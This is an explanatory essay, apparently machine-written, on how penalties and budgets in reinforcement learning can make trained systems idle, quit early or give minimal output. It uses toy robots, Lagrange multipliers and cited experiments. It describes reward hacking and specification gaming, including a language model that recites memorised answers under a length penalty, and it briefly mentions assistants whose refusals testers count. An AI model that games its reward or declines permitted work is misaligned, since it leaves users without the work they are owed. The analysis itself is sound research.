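# How Penalties and Budgets Teach AI Systems to Do Too Little

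## Rewards, penalties, and three ways of doing too little

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores the results of the system's actions, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring actions more likely. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and large language models this way. Most useful behaviour uses resources such as electricity or computing time, or risks an accident, so designers often subtract a penalty for these from the reward. Doing almost nothing may then become the easiest way to get a good score, in which case the trained system stands still, answers in a few words or declines the task.

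Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner earns 10 points if the floor is clean at the end of the day and none if it is dirty, and loses points for every metre it drives. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its movements, usually a trained neural network. The *return* of a policy is the average total reward it collects over an episode, which here is one day. Distance is a *cost*, a quantity the designer wants to keep low and counts separately from the task reward. A *penalty* is a cost multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the reward. The *null policy* is the policy that does nothing, which for this robot means staying in the dock.

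| Policy | Metres | Floor | Return at 0.1 points per metre | Return at 0.3 points per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route | 45 | clean | 5.5 | −3.5 |
| Ordinary route | 60 | clean | 4 | −8 |
| Roundabout route | 110 | clean | −1 | −23 |
| Aimless wandering | 80 | dirty | −8 | −24 |
| Staying in the dock | 0 | dirty | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.1 points per metre, the shortest route has the best return. At 0.3 points per metre, every policy that moves ends the day below zero, so staying at the dock has the best return.

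The designer could replace the penalty with a *constraint*, or budget, which limits how far the robot can travel but doesn't penalise distance below the limit. With a limit of 70 metres, the 45-metre and 60-metre routes both return 10, and staying at the dock returns 0. Shortening a route that already meets the limit earns nothing, so the robot has no incentive to stay at the dock. But a limit of 40 metres rules out every route that cleans the floor, and the robot can then do no better than stay at the dock. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out more generally in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints and their weights.

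### Reward hacking

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so the reward they write is a *proxy* for the *true reward*, the one they would use if they could specify it. *Reward hacking* means scoring higher on the proxy while doing worse at the intended task.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if a change of policy could raise the expected return on the proxy and lower it on the true reward. Formally, there must be two policies π and π′ such that J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′), where J is a policy's expected return.

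Suppose that wear and electricity are really worth 0.02 points a metre to the robot's owner. With the written charge at 0.3, switching from the ordinary route to the dock raises the written return from −8 to 0 but lowers the true return from 8.8 to 0, so the written and true rewards are a hackable pair. The pair is also hackable with the charge at 0.1, even though the best-scoring policy there cleans the floor, because switching from the roundabout route to the dock raises the written return from −1 to 0 and lowers the true return from 7.8 to 0. Training may never make either switch. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is strict, "arguably too strict", and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

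Their main theorem covers the case where the robot may choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, and neither reward gives every policy the same return. A pair of rewards is then unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order. The argument is easiest if the robot can toss a weighted coin at the start of the day to decide which of two policies to follow. In an unhackable pair, some policy is best on both rewards and some policy is worst on both, and the coin can choose between these two. For any given policy, some weight on the coin matches that policy's return on the proxy, and some weight matches its return on the true reward. If the two weights differ, a weight halfway between them beats the given policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. The weights must therefore agree for every policy, so the two rankings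 are identical. Any charge other than 0.02 therefore puts some two of the robot's policies in the wrong order.

More pairs of rewards can be unhackable when only a finite list of policies is considered. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, must not all lie on one line.

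Laidlaw and colleagues find the requirement of identical rankings too restrictive to be useful, so they start from behaviour the designer already knows. For example, the owner's old vacuum cleaner might have bounced off the furniture at random and got the floor clean on most days. If the written and true rewards rise and fall together over that behaviour, the written reward is a reasonable proxy. Hacking occurs when optimising that proxy leaves the true reward lower than the old machine achieved. Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition, this one has a threshold, and it doesn't count absurd proxies or merely mediocre results as hacking.

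The usual sign in a training log that a system is exploiting its reward formula is a proxy score that rises between two steps while an independent measure of the task falls. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this as its working signal but warns that it misses some cases. A robot that starts training in the dock, with the charge at 0.3, exploits the formula from the first day, but the log never shows a fall because the robot has no task performance to lose.

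### Economy, degenerate minimum and collapse

A drop in distance driven, or in words written, can mean one of three things.

*Intended economy* is the outcome the designer wanted, in which the system does less and still completes the task. The robot switches from the 60-metre route to the 45-metre route, and the floor is as clean as before.

In a *degenerate minimum*, the null policy or something close to it scores best on the objective as written. (It is called a "minimum" because objectives are often written as losses, where lower is better.) The robot that loses 0.3 points for every metre it travels and stays in its dock is doing what is optimal under the objective its designer wrote, so more or better training will only make it stay there more reliably.

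*Collapse* is a failure of training in which a better-scoring policy exists, but training either never finds it or finds it and then loses it. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 points for every metre it drives and could score 5.5 a day. At first it wanders aimlessly, scoring −8 a day, and never covers the whole floor. Each metre it cuts raises its score, so it drives less and less until it stays in the dock and scores 0.

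One reward can produce more than one of these outcomes. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics twice with a bonus for short correct answers, changing only the random seed. One run cut the length of its answers by 59 per cent and ended at 84.4 per cent accuracy, against 88.8 for the untrained model. The other ended at 59.6 per cent accuracy. The better run is mostly an example of economy, though it is up to the designer whether the shorter answers justify losing 4.4 points of accuracy.

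Researchers often use "collapse" more loosely, for any sudden fall in output and task performance, whatever the cause. Lee and colleagues count a run as collapsed when its answers fall below a set length, for example 500 tokens (word fragments), and its accuracy stays at least 5 per cent under its peak for 200 training steps. Neither condition depends on the reward, so the criterion doesn't identify what caused the collapse.

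### What the reward did while the output shrank

An independent measure of task performance is enough to recognise intended economy. Distinguishing a degenerate minimum from a failure of training also requires checking whether the measured reward rose as the output shrank.

In *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw both patterns when they trained language models with length penalties, which are reward terms that favour shorter outputs. With one such penalty, the outputs shrank drastically while the reward kept rising, and the model switched from reasoning to reciting memorised answers. They call this "length collapse" and class it as reward hacking. With another, reward and output length fell together, which they call "training collapse".

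A lasting fall in reward is almost conclusive evidence that training has lost a better policy, because the policy from before the fall scored higher on the same formula. Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026), in *Zero Collapse*, describe bidding programs that learn to win auctions at a profit and then drift into bids too low to win. A losing bid costs nothing and earns nothing, so once almost every bid loses, the simplest training methods have no signal to learn from. A fall can also happen without any flaw in the objective. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a language model whose training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 because the software that generated its answers and the software that updated it computed slightly different probabilities. With the same reward but no discrepancy, the score reached 0.753.

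We can conclude less from a rising reward. The robot that wandered, gave up and stayed in its dock improved from −8 to 0, even though a score of 5.5 was available. Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous*, a standard exercise for learning algorithms, has the same structure. A car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to climb out. It earns 100 points at the top and loses 0.1 times the square of the engine force at every step, for at most 999 steps. A car that applies random force and never gets out loses about 33 points on average, while a parked car loses none. An older description of the task, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, sets the target score at over 90 and warns that a car that does not reach the top soon enough will stop moving and never find it. In the log of such a run, the reward rises as the car stops moving, just as it would in a degenerate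 minimum.

Parking is a *local optimum* here, meaning that it is better than every similar policy but far worse than a distant one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a simplified model of training, that training can shift probability toward outputs with mediocre reward and stay near them for an arbitrarily long time. The expected reward never falls while this happens, so a smooth reward curve doesn't prove that training has found the best policy.

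When the reward rises, it is therefore also necessary to use the same formula to score a policy known to do the task. If the working policy scores higher than the idle one, training has failed. If it scores lower, the objective itself favours idleness over that way of working, although another way of doing the task, with smaller penalties, might still score higher than idling. Some methods change the penalty weight during training, so rewards recorded under different weights must be recalculated with a single weight before they can be compared.

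Both causes can operate in one system. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) considers simulated pedestrians that are penalized for the energy they use. Early in training, they use energy without reaching their goals, so they learn to slow down and stop, which is a local optimum. Standing still can also be the true optimum, because the usual training methods discount later rewards and the loss from never arriving comes late. Fixing only one of these problems would still leave pedestrians that stand still.

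The term "reward hacking" suits a degenerate minimum because the written score is high, the task is undone, and the formula is to blame. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use their title phrase for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses its purpose, and they trace it to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". "Reward hacking" does not fit a collapse with falling reward, because the system has gained nothing from the formula. A local optimum is harder to classify. The change from the roundabout route to the dock raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, and Skalse and colleagues note that known cases of hacking are not always optimal on the proxy. Still, the written objective gives its highest score to a robot that cleans. Calling the idle robot a hacker leads the engineer to rewrite the reward when better exploration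 or a different starting point might be enough. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training language models, Verma (2026) puts "Collapse Failures" and "Reward-Driven Failures" in separate chapters. When reward climbs and evaluation scores drop, Verma first checks the components of the reward.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical analysis can prove which policy is best on a stated objective, and no experiment can do that for a large system. It is much less useful for predicting where training will end up. Existing theorems about the course of training rest on simplifications. Shang and colleagues, for example, assume a simple form of policy, a single input, and exact gradients (the direction each update should take, free of sampling error).

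Controlled training runs can identify a cause. Lee and colleagues varied the reward and kept the model, the data and the number of steps fixed, so they can attribute differences between runs to the reward, unless those differences arose by chance. Chance matters a good deal, as their two seeds show, and many experiments use only a few seeds. Kumar and colleagues, for example, ran three per setting. Most such work also uses small models or toy environments, so its numbers may not hold for large models.

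Tests of released AI products can show that a system does too little, but they seldom show why. An outside tester can count how often an assistant refuses, or measure how short its answers become under a tight budget. The tester usually cannot see the reward function or the training log, and therefore cannot tell whether the reward rose as the output shrank.

Case reports show that a failure is possible. By 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and from researchers who wrote in. People send in striking or funny examples, and nobody counts the runs in which nothing odd happened, so such a collection cannot be used to estimate how often specification gaming occurs. Many of the reports are also too brief to rule out a bug or a training failure.

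## When doing nothing is the best-scoring policy

The vacuum cleaner's best policy is to clean when the penalty is 0.1 points per metre, but to stay in the dock when it is 0.3. Earning the 10 points takes at least 45 metres of driving, so above 10/45, or about 0.22 points per metre, the total penalty for cleaning exceeds the reward. Other combinations of reward and penalty have a similar threshold, which can be found with a few lines of algebra.

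### The threshold

Let J_R be the task reward that a policy collects in an episode, on average, and J_C its average total cost. The designer chooses a penalty weight λ (lambda), and training looks for the policy with the highest value of

J_R − λJ_C.

Suppose the null policy has zero reward and zero cost, so it scores 0 whatever the weight λ. It is optimal if no other policy π scores above 0, which means that J_R(π) − λJ_C(π) ≤ 0 for every π. For a policy with positive cost, this condition is λ ≥ J_R(π)/J_C(π). For a policy with zero cost, it is J_R(π) ≤ 0, whatever the weight. So if no zero-cost policy earns a positive reward, the null policy is optimal exactly when λ is at least the largest ratio of reward to cost among the policies with positive cost. (If the null policy earns some reward, the ratio uses the extra reward over that amount.) Randomizing between two policies cannot raise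 this maximum, because the mixture's ratio lies between theirs.

Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each parcel it delivers, and its cost is the number of times it bumps into a shelf. It has three possible policies.

| Policy | Parcels | Bumps | Score at λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
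| Fast | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −22 |

Driving fast scores 10 − 8λ and driving carefully scores 6 − 2λ, so driving fast scores higher when λ is below 2/3. Driving carefully then scores best until λ reaches 3, which is its ratio of parcels to bumps. Above 3, the robot scores best by standing still.

The threshold depends on the policy that gives the most reward per unit of cost, which may not be the one that does the task best. It also depends on what the robot can learn. If its sensors are too poor for careful driving, it can learn only the fast policy, and the threshold drops from 3 to 10/8, or 1.25. The same reward formula, with a weight of 2, would then produce a careful robot in one warehouse and an idle one in another.

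The best-scoring policy can also be to do nothing only some of the time. Suppose that on some shifts the aisles are cluttered and the best the robot can do is deliver 6 parcels with 8 bumps, or 0.75 parcels per bump. With λ at 1, the optimal policy works on the clear shifts and stands still on the cluttered ones. The average number of parcels falls but doesn't reach zero, so anyone who looks only at the average may miss that the robot delivers nothing on the cluttered shifts.

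A designer who already has one working policy can use the threshold as a check before training. If someone has driven the robot by hand and delivered 10 parcels with 8 bumps, idling cannot be the best-scoring policy at any weight below 1.25, even if nobody knows about the careful policy. Training may still fail to find a policy better than idling. If a bump does more harm than three parcels are worth, a weight above 3 is correct and the robot should stand still.

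### A budget instead of a price

The alternative is to limit the cost directly:

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d,

where d is the budget. The usual setting for this problem is a *constrained Markov decision process*. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the system observes a state and takes an action, and these two determine the chances of each next state and reward. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with its own limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. Its publisher, Routledge, describes its subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as keeping delays short while maximising throughput. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main framework for research on systems that must avoid harm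 while they learn. They released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with separate rewards and costs, along with it.

With a budget of 2 bumps per shift, the warehouse robot's best policy is to drive carefully, and it gains nothing by cutting its bumps to 1 or 0. With a budget of 8, it should drive fast. With a budget of 1, careful driving causes too many bumps, while idling leaves the budget unused. The best policy is then to toss a fair coin before each shift, driving carefully on heads and idling on tails, which averages 1 bump and 3 parcels. Driving fast on one shift in eight and idling on the rest would also average 1 bump, but only 1.25 parcels.

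Such coin-tossing is normal in constrained problems. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) notes, following Altman, that the optimal policy may have to choose its actions at random. One can find such a policy by describing each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state. Reward and cost are then weighted sums of these shares, so the problem becomes a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves, for long-run averages in a class of finite problems, that with K constraints an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states, so one state is enough when there is a single budget.

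If the budget is 1 bump on average, a robot that idles every other shift is not malfunctioning. It may still surprise a designer who expected it to work every shift and be twice as careful. No such policy is available here, and how the bumps are spread over shifts doesn't affect the score.

The answer changes if the limit applies to each shift separately. If careful driving causes 2 bumps every shift, a limit of 1 per shift rules it out, and the robot can only idle. The vacuum cleaner with a 40-metre limit had the same problem. If its limit had applied to the average over many days, it could have driven the 45-metre route on eight days out of nine and earned an average of 8.9 points a day. Ray and colleagues list several stricter kinds of limit that other researchers have used, including limits on the chance that an episode's total cost exceeds some level, on the average cost of the worst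 episodes, and on the expected cost in each state. These suit hazards better than a limit on the average, but they also make it more likely that only the null policy complies.

### Multipliers that overshoot

Most training programs cannot handle a budget directly, so they turn it back into a penalty and adjust the weight as they go. The adjustable weight is a *Lagrange multiplier*, and the combined objective, the *Lagrangian*, is

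L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d).

The program searches for the policy that maximizes L and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 that minimizes it. If a policy is over budget, raising λ lowers L without limit, so the policy cannot be the solution. If a policy is under budget, L is smallest at λ = 0, where only the task reward remains.

For the warehouse robot with a budget of 1, the best score available at each λ is 10 − 7λ up to λ = 2/3, then 6 − λ up to λ = 3, and λ after that. This best score is lowest at λ = 3, where it equals 3. That is also the number of parcels the coin-tossing robot delivers, as it should be. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) cites a theorem that the two versions of such a problem always have the same optimal value. The multiplier also measures how much a slightly larger budget would increase deliveries. Raising the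 limit from 1 bump to 1.1 would let the robot deliver 3.3 parcels instead of 3.

But 3 is also the threshold for idleness. The two values coincide whenever the budget is positive but smaller than what the policy with the best ratio would use, which here means any budget between 0 and 2. At λ = 3 exactly, idling, careful driving and every mixture of them have the same score, so maximizing the score doesn't single out the fair coin. At 3.01 the robot's best policy is never to move, and at 2.99 it is to drive carefully on every shift, which causes twice the permitted number of bumps.

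The usual rule for adjusting the multiplier is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.1, each update during careful driving raises λ by 0.1, because the robot is one bump over budget, and each update during idling lowers it by 0.1. If the robot switched at once to whatever was optimal, λ would hover around 3 and the robot would alternate between working and idling. In practice the policy takes time to relearn. Suppose it needs 20 updates. The multiplier then climbs to about 5 before the robot stops moving. Idling brings it back to 3 in 20 updates, but the robot goes on idling for another 20 while it relearns how to drive. Over a full cycle it still averages 1 bump and 3 parcels, yet someone who ends training during an idle phase will deploy a robot that never moves.

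Calvo-Fullana and colleagues demonstrated this on a small problem. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a point between them. Flipping a coin at every move solves the problem. No fixed weights lead to this solution, because most make one extreme policy optimal, and the single pair that doesn't makes all policies equally good. During training with adjustable multipliers, the agent's behaviour in one region flipped between always staying and always leaving. The relevant multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000, and the multiplier kept growing in between. To fix this, they give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier after deployment, so that the switching produces the right average. This works for a task that repeats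 indefinitely but is less useful to someone who needs one fixed policy.

A multiplier that adjusts faster is not necessarily better. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, look at the multiplier that is exactly optimal against a fixed policy. It is zero if the policy is under budget and as large as the program allows if the policy is over. In the warehouse example, with a maximum of 10, careful driving is over budget, so λ jumps to 10 and the robot idles. Idling is under budget, so λ drops to 0, which makes fast driving the best policy. That causes 8 bumps, so λ returns to 10 and the robot idles again, and it would never drive carefully after the first jump.

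Several methods soften these swings. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes controllers that react to the current excess and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated excess. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) observes that a lagging multiplier leads to unsafe behaviour while it is small and excessive caution once it has grown. It adds a correction to the policy update that acts only while the system is over budget, which reduces the need for a large multiplier. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a continuous response. This response can become positive while the system is still within its budget, which gives earlier warning but also means that going further below the limit is rewarded again for a time. The ordinary rule also does this whenever an earlier overrun has left the multiplier above zero. In the constrained problem, going further below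 the limit earns nothing, but training only approximates that problem.

### What a budget cures and what it leaves

Ray and colleagues give two reasons for preferring constraints to a fixed penalty. First, a designer who wants a certain level of safety cannot work out beforehand which penalty weight will produce it. If the weight is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the system "may fail to learn anything". Second, a fixed weight does nothing to keep the system safe during training, even if it leads to safe behaviour in the end. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which further reductions in measured unsafe behaviour don't make the system meaningfully safer. A budget has such a point built in, while a fixed penalty rewards every further reduction at the same rate, down to zero.

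The saturation argument is the most relevant to idleness. With λ at 4, the warehouse robot gains 2 points by switching from careful driving to idling. With a budget of 2 bumps, the same switch loses it 6 points, because it no longer gains anything by avoiding the last two bumps. The designer also doesn't need to know how many parcels a bump is worth.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, extend the case to deep learning in general. In their example, the goal is to choose a number x between 0 and π/2 that makes a task loss, cos x, as small as possible while keeping a cost, sin x, at or below a limit ε. The best choice uses the whole budget, so sin x = ε. If the designer instead adds c times the cost to the loss, then for c below 1 the best choice is x = π/2, which exceeds the limit, and for c above 1 it is x = 0, which has no cost and the worst possible task loss.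 At c = 1 these two extremes tie. No value of c gives the intended answer, so a designer who tunes c will see the system switch directly from exceeding the limit to doing nothing.

The example is a little less damaging for systems that can randomise. When ε is 0.5, the intended answer has a task loss of about 0.87, while choosing between the two extremes with a fair coin has the same average cost and a task loss of 0.5. A network that must give one fixed output doesn't have that option, and neither does a system whose limit applies to every case.

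Ramirez and colleagues also point out that constraints make designers more accountable, because everyone can see when a designer loosens a stated limit, while lowering a weight looks like routine tuning. They warn, however, that a system that meets its limit on the training data may break it on new data. They also accept that a penalty may be the better choice when the designer has a preference to trade against other goals rather than a fixed requirement. Saving electricity and computing time is often a preference of this kind. If the owner knows what a kilowatt-hour costs, charging the system that price is sensible, and a budget could make it leave a profitable job undone.

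The main objection Ray and colleagues address is that somebody still has to write the cost function. If it omits some kinds of harm or penalises harmless acts, the system will still misbehave, and constrained learning is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also be used to learn costs. They also conjecture that stating the "don't"s separately from the "do"s makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies to any job a robot may have, while a reward for assembling one product helps little with another.

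That reply is reasonable, but it concedes the central point. They offer the benefits of separation as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it because they use hand-written cost functions. For idleness, a budget replaces one number that the designer can get wrong with another. The new number is easier to check because it is in bumps or metres, which the designer can compare with the record of a machine that already works. If the old vacuum cleaner drove 60 metres a day, a limit of 40 immediately looks too low. A weight of 0.3 is harder to recognise as too high, though the threshold calculation would show it.

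A convergence proof does not guarantee a useful policy when the budget is too tight. Both Calvo-Fullana and colleagues and Belouadah and colleagues assume that some policy meets the limits with a margin. When the constraint is a cap on cost and idling incurs no cost, the null policy satisfies this assumption for any positive budget. A method can therefore meet every condition of its theorem, converge, and still produce a system that hardly does anything. Something similar can happen even when the budget is achievable. On Safety Gym's four-legged robot, one multiplier method kept costs close to the limit but had a return of 0.0 relative to unconstrained training.

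### Quitting to avoid the charge

Some reward functions penalise time instead of effort, for example by subtracting 0.1 points for every step until the task is done. Standing still then loses as many points per step as working. If the episode has a fixed maximum length and can end early only by completing the task, every policy that fails to finish loses the same total, so the penalty favours finishing sooner. But if the system can also end the episode by falling over, driving off the edge of the map or declaring that it has finished, it can stop the penalty without doing the task.

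Suppose a robot searches a building for a lost key. It earns 10 points if it finds the key, loses 0.1 points per step, and takes 60 steps on average, whether or not it succeeds. It can leave by the front door at any time for a score of 0. If it has probability p of finding the key, searching scores 10p − 6 on average. That is −1 at p = 0.5, so the robot should leave immediately, and 2 at p = 0.8, so it should search. In general, leaving immediately scores higher when the chance of success times the reward is less than the expected total penalty for steps.

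The chance of success usually changes during training. A robot that will eventually find the key nine times out of ten may start at one in twenty, when searching is worth −5.5 points. Leaving is the better choice at that stage, but a robot that leaves gets no practice at searching. A 2-point penalty for leaving without the key would keep a robot with p = 0.5 searching, since searching is worth −1 and leaving would be worth −2, but it wouldn't be enough at the start. And if each step really costs the owner the equivalent of 0.1 points, a penalty that keeps a mediocre robot searching wastes the owner's money.

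The penalty for each step can be unintentional. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found such a penalty in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. In the methods they studied, a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert, and the system gets more reward when D is higher. One common formula for the reward is log D, which is never above zero because D is a probability. In effect, the system is penalized at every step, however good its imitation. The software gives zero reward after an episode ends, often without the programmer having chosen this, so the system can avoid further penalties by ending the episode. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this *termination bias*.

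Another formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative and has the opposite effect. The system is rewarded for staying in the episode, so it may circle near the expert's path to delay finishing. Kostrikov and colleagues showed how strong this effect is by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every action, which removes all information about the expert and leaves a constant reward per step. A simulated hopping robot trained this way still reached about a third of the expert's score, because the task consists mostly of staying upright. A third formula can give positive or negative rewards, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the system's actions, so most rewards are negative and the system often learns to end its episodes early.

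Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a state that the system stays in forever and to learn a reward for that state too. With a discount factor of 0.99, which makes each step's reward count 1 per cent less than the one before, a reward of −0.1 per step in the final state adds up to −9.9. Quitting then no longer avoids the penalty, unless the expert also ended episodes there. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* cautions that this may not be enough to tell endings apart when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task.

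### A trap on the way to the best policy

In Continuous Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, reaching the top scores higher than parking. Its training log looks similar to those of the earlier cases, but in those, comparing scores showed that idling won. The energy penalty is 0.1a² per step, where a is the engine force, between −1 and 1. A car that uses full force at every step loses at most 99.9 points in 999 steps, so any run that reaches the top and earns the 100 points beats parking, which scores 0. A run that meets Gym's target of 90 has lost only 10 points, so its a² values add up to 100. Its ratio of reward to total a² is therefore 1, ten times the penalty weight of 0.1. By the threshold test, the weight would have to be at least ten times higher before parking became the best-scoring policy.

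Discounting narrows the gap. With a discount factor of 0.99, a car that uses full force and arrives after 100 steps has a discounted score of about 30, which is still much better than a parked car's score. If it takes longer than about 240 steps, it scores less than the parked car, even though it reaches the goal.

Until the car first reaches the top, its only feedback is the energy penalty, so it can improve its score only by using less force. Halving the range of a randomly chosen force cuts the average penalty for a full episode from about 33 points to about 8, but it also makes the car less likely to build up enough speed to reach the top and earn the 100 points.

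Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often this happens. They trained the car with DDPG, a standard algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action and shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimates. DDPG needs some source of variety, so they tried adding random noise either to the car's actions or to the weights of the policy network. They ran 1,000 trials of each and stopped any trial in which the car had not reached the top within 50,000 steps. The car reached the top at least once in 22 per cent of the trials with noise on the actions and 42 per cent of those with noise on the weights.

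Colas and colleagues compared this with a *goal exploration process*, a search method that ignores the reward. It first tries a few random policies and records what each one did, such as how far the car went and how much energy it used. Then it repeatedly picks a random outcome as a target, finds the recorded policy that came closest, and changes that policy slightly. It reached the top after about 3,900 steps on average with a very simple policy, and after about 3,800 with the same network as DDPG, so the simplicity of the policy doesn't explain the difference. It often succeeded during its opening phase, when the policies were essentially random. They conclude that the problem is easy when the reward doesn't mislead the search.

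The comparison is good evidence that the failure lies in training, because only the search method changed. It doesn't separate the effect of the energy penalty from that of never having reached the goal reward, which would leave DDPG little to learn from even without the penalty. When Colas and colleagues gave DDPG the experience collected by the reward-blind search, a combination they call GEP-PG, it did slightly better on this task than DDPG alone but still worse than the search by itself.

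An energy budget would remove the misleading part of the signal. Random pushing for 999 steps uses about 333 units of a², so with a limit of 400, a multiplier that starts at zero would normally stay there. The car would then gain nothing by slowing down. But it would also have no incentive to rock back and forth, and it would still have to reach the top by chance before the 100 points could affect what it learned.

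## Experiments with simulated agents and robots

The examples so far have had one penalty each. A robot or video-game character usually must follow several rules, and a designer who turns every rule into a penalty must choose a weight for each. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly choosing these weights gets harder as rules are added. Their simulated character earns 1 point for reaching a goal and small amounts for getting closer. It should also look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time, and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time.

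The researchers first subtracted a penalty from the reward for every step on which the character broke a rule. For each rule they tried seven weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, so one rule took 7 training runs, two took 49 and three took 343. With only the marker rule, all seven characters complied, and many also did well at reaching the goal. With the marker and lava rules together, 2 of the 49 runs produced a character that did both, and with all three rules, none of the 343 runs did.

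Some of the failed characters obeyed the rules and did badly at the task, while others broke the rules, so not all 343 cases show idleness. The search is also slightly biased against penalties. Each combination of weights got a single run, so an unlucky seed could have spoiled a good setting, and the seven values have wide gaps between them, though few designers would have the resources for a finer search.

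### A floor under the task

Roy and colleagues instead state each rule as a limit on the share of steps that break it, and use Lagrange multipliers to set the weights. A limit of 1 per cent of steps in lava is easy to understand without a trial run, whereas a limit on an arbitrary cost score usually isn't. They tried five rules, adding a speed limit and a limit on time spent off the ground. The character could reach the goal while following any one rule. With all five at once, it met every limit but failed completely at the task. They call this a "trivial behavior", and the character could hardly do anything else without breaking a rule.

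Their method made this more likely. When they set an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, the rule's multiplier kept growing until it wrecked the training. They therefore rescaled the weights on the rules and the task reward to always add up to 1. This leaves almost no weight for the task while the character is still breaking several rules.

The remedy is one more constraint: the character must reach the goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. The null policy fails this requirement, and the multiplier for success rises until the character starts arriving. Arrivals are rare at first and teach it little, so Roy and colleagues also apply the success multiplier to the ordinary task reward, which pays for every bit of progress. The weight on that reward becomes

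max(λ₀, λ_success),

where λ₀ is whatever the rescaling leaves for the task. With this change the character met all five limits and reached the goal. The method also worked on a much larger map with four rules and a success floor of 80 per cent, although training there took up to 50 million steps instead of 10 million.

The earlier failure therefore came from training, since a character could have followed all five rules and still reached the goal. The floor rules out the idle policy without changing the best one.

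A designer can also set the floor too high. With a budget of 1 bump, the warehouse robot can deliver at most 3 parcels per shift on average, so no policy could also meet a floor of 5. Training would then fail to satisfy one requirement or the other, and the designer would at least learn that they conflict, whereas a robot that idles within its budget gives no sign of a problem.

### Subtracting costs in Doom

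Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) ran a larger test with *HASARD*, a set of six tasks built on the video game Doom. Each task has three levels of difficulty, and the agent sees only what a player would see on the screen. They trained agents with six methods, for 500 million steps and with five seeds each. In the task Remedy Rush, the agent earns points for collecting health items and incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. Compared with the easiest level, the hardest has fewer health items and twice as many harmful ones, and the lights go out at intervals.

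The table gives results for five of the methods on that level. The last column is the published average reward minus the published average cost.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore costs | 53.16 | 68.27 | −15.11 |
| Subtract costs, with a weight of 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| Ordinary Lagrange multiplier | 8.02 | 9.74 | −1.72 |
| Multiplier that also reacts to trends in cost | 13.51 | 5.14 | 8.37 |
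| P3O, which penalises only cost above the budget | 14.29 | 4.19 | 10.10 |

The agent trained on reward minus cost has almost stopped playing. Idling is not the best policy for that objective, because P3O's agent would have scored 10.10 on it. By the threshold test, idling would beat P3O's agent only if the cost weight were at least 14.29/4.19, or about 3.4. Training discounts later rewards and costs, but both arrive throughout the game, so discounting is unlikely to change which policy scores higher.

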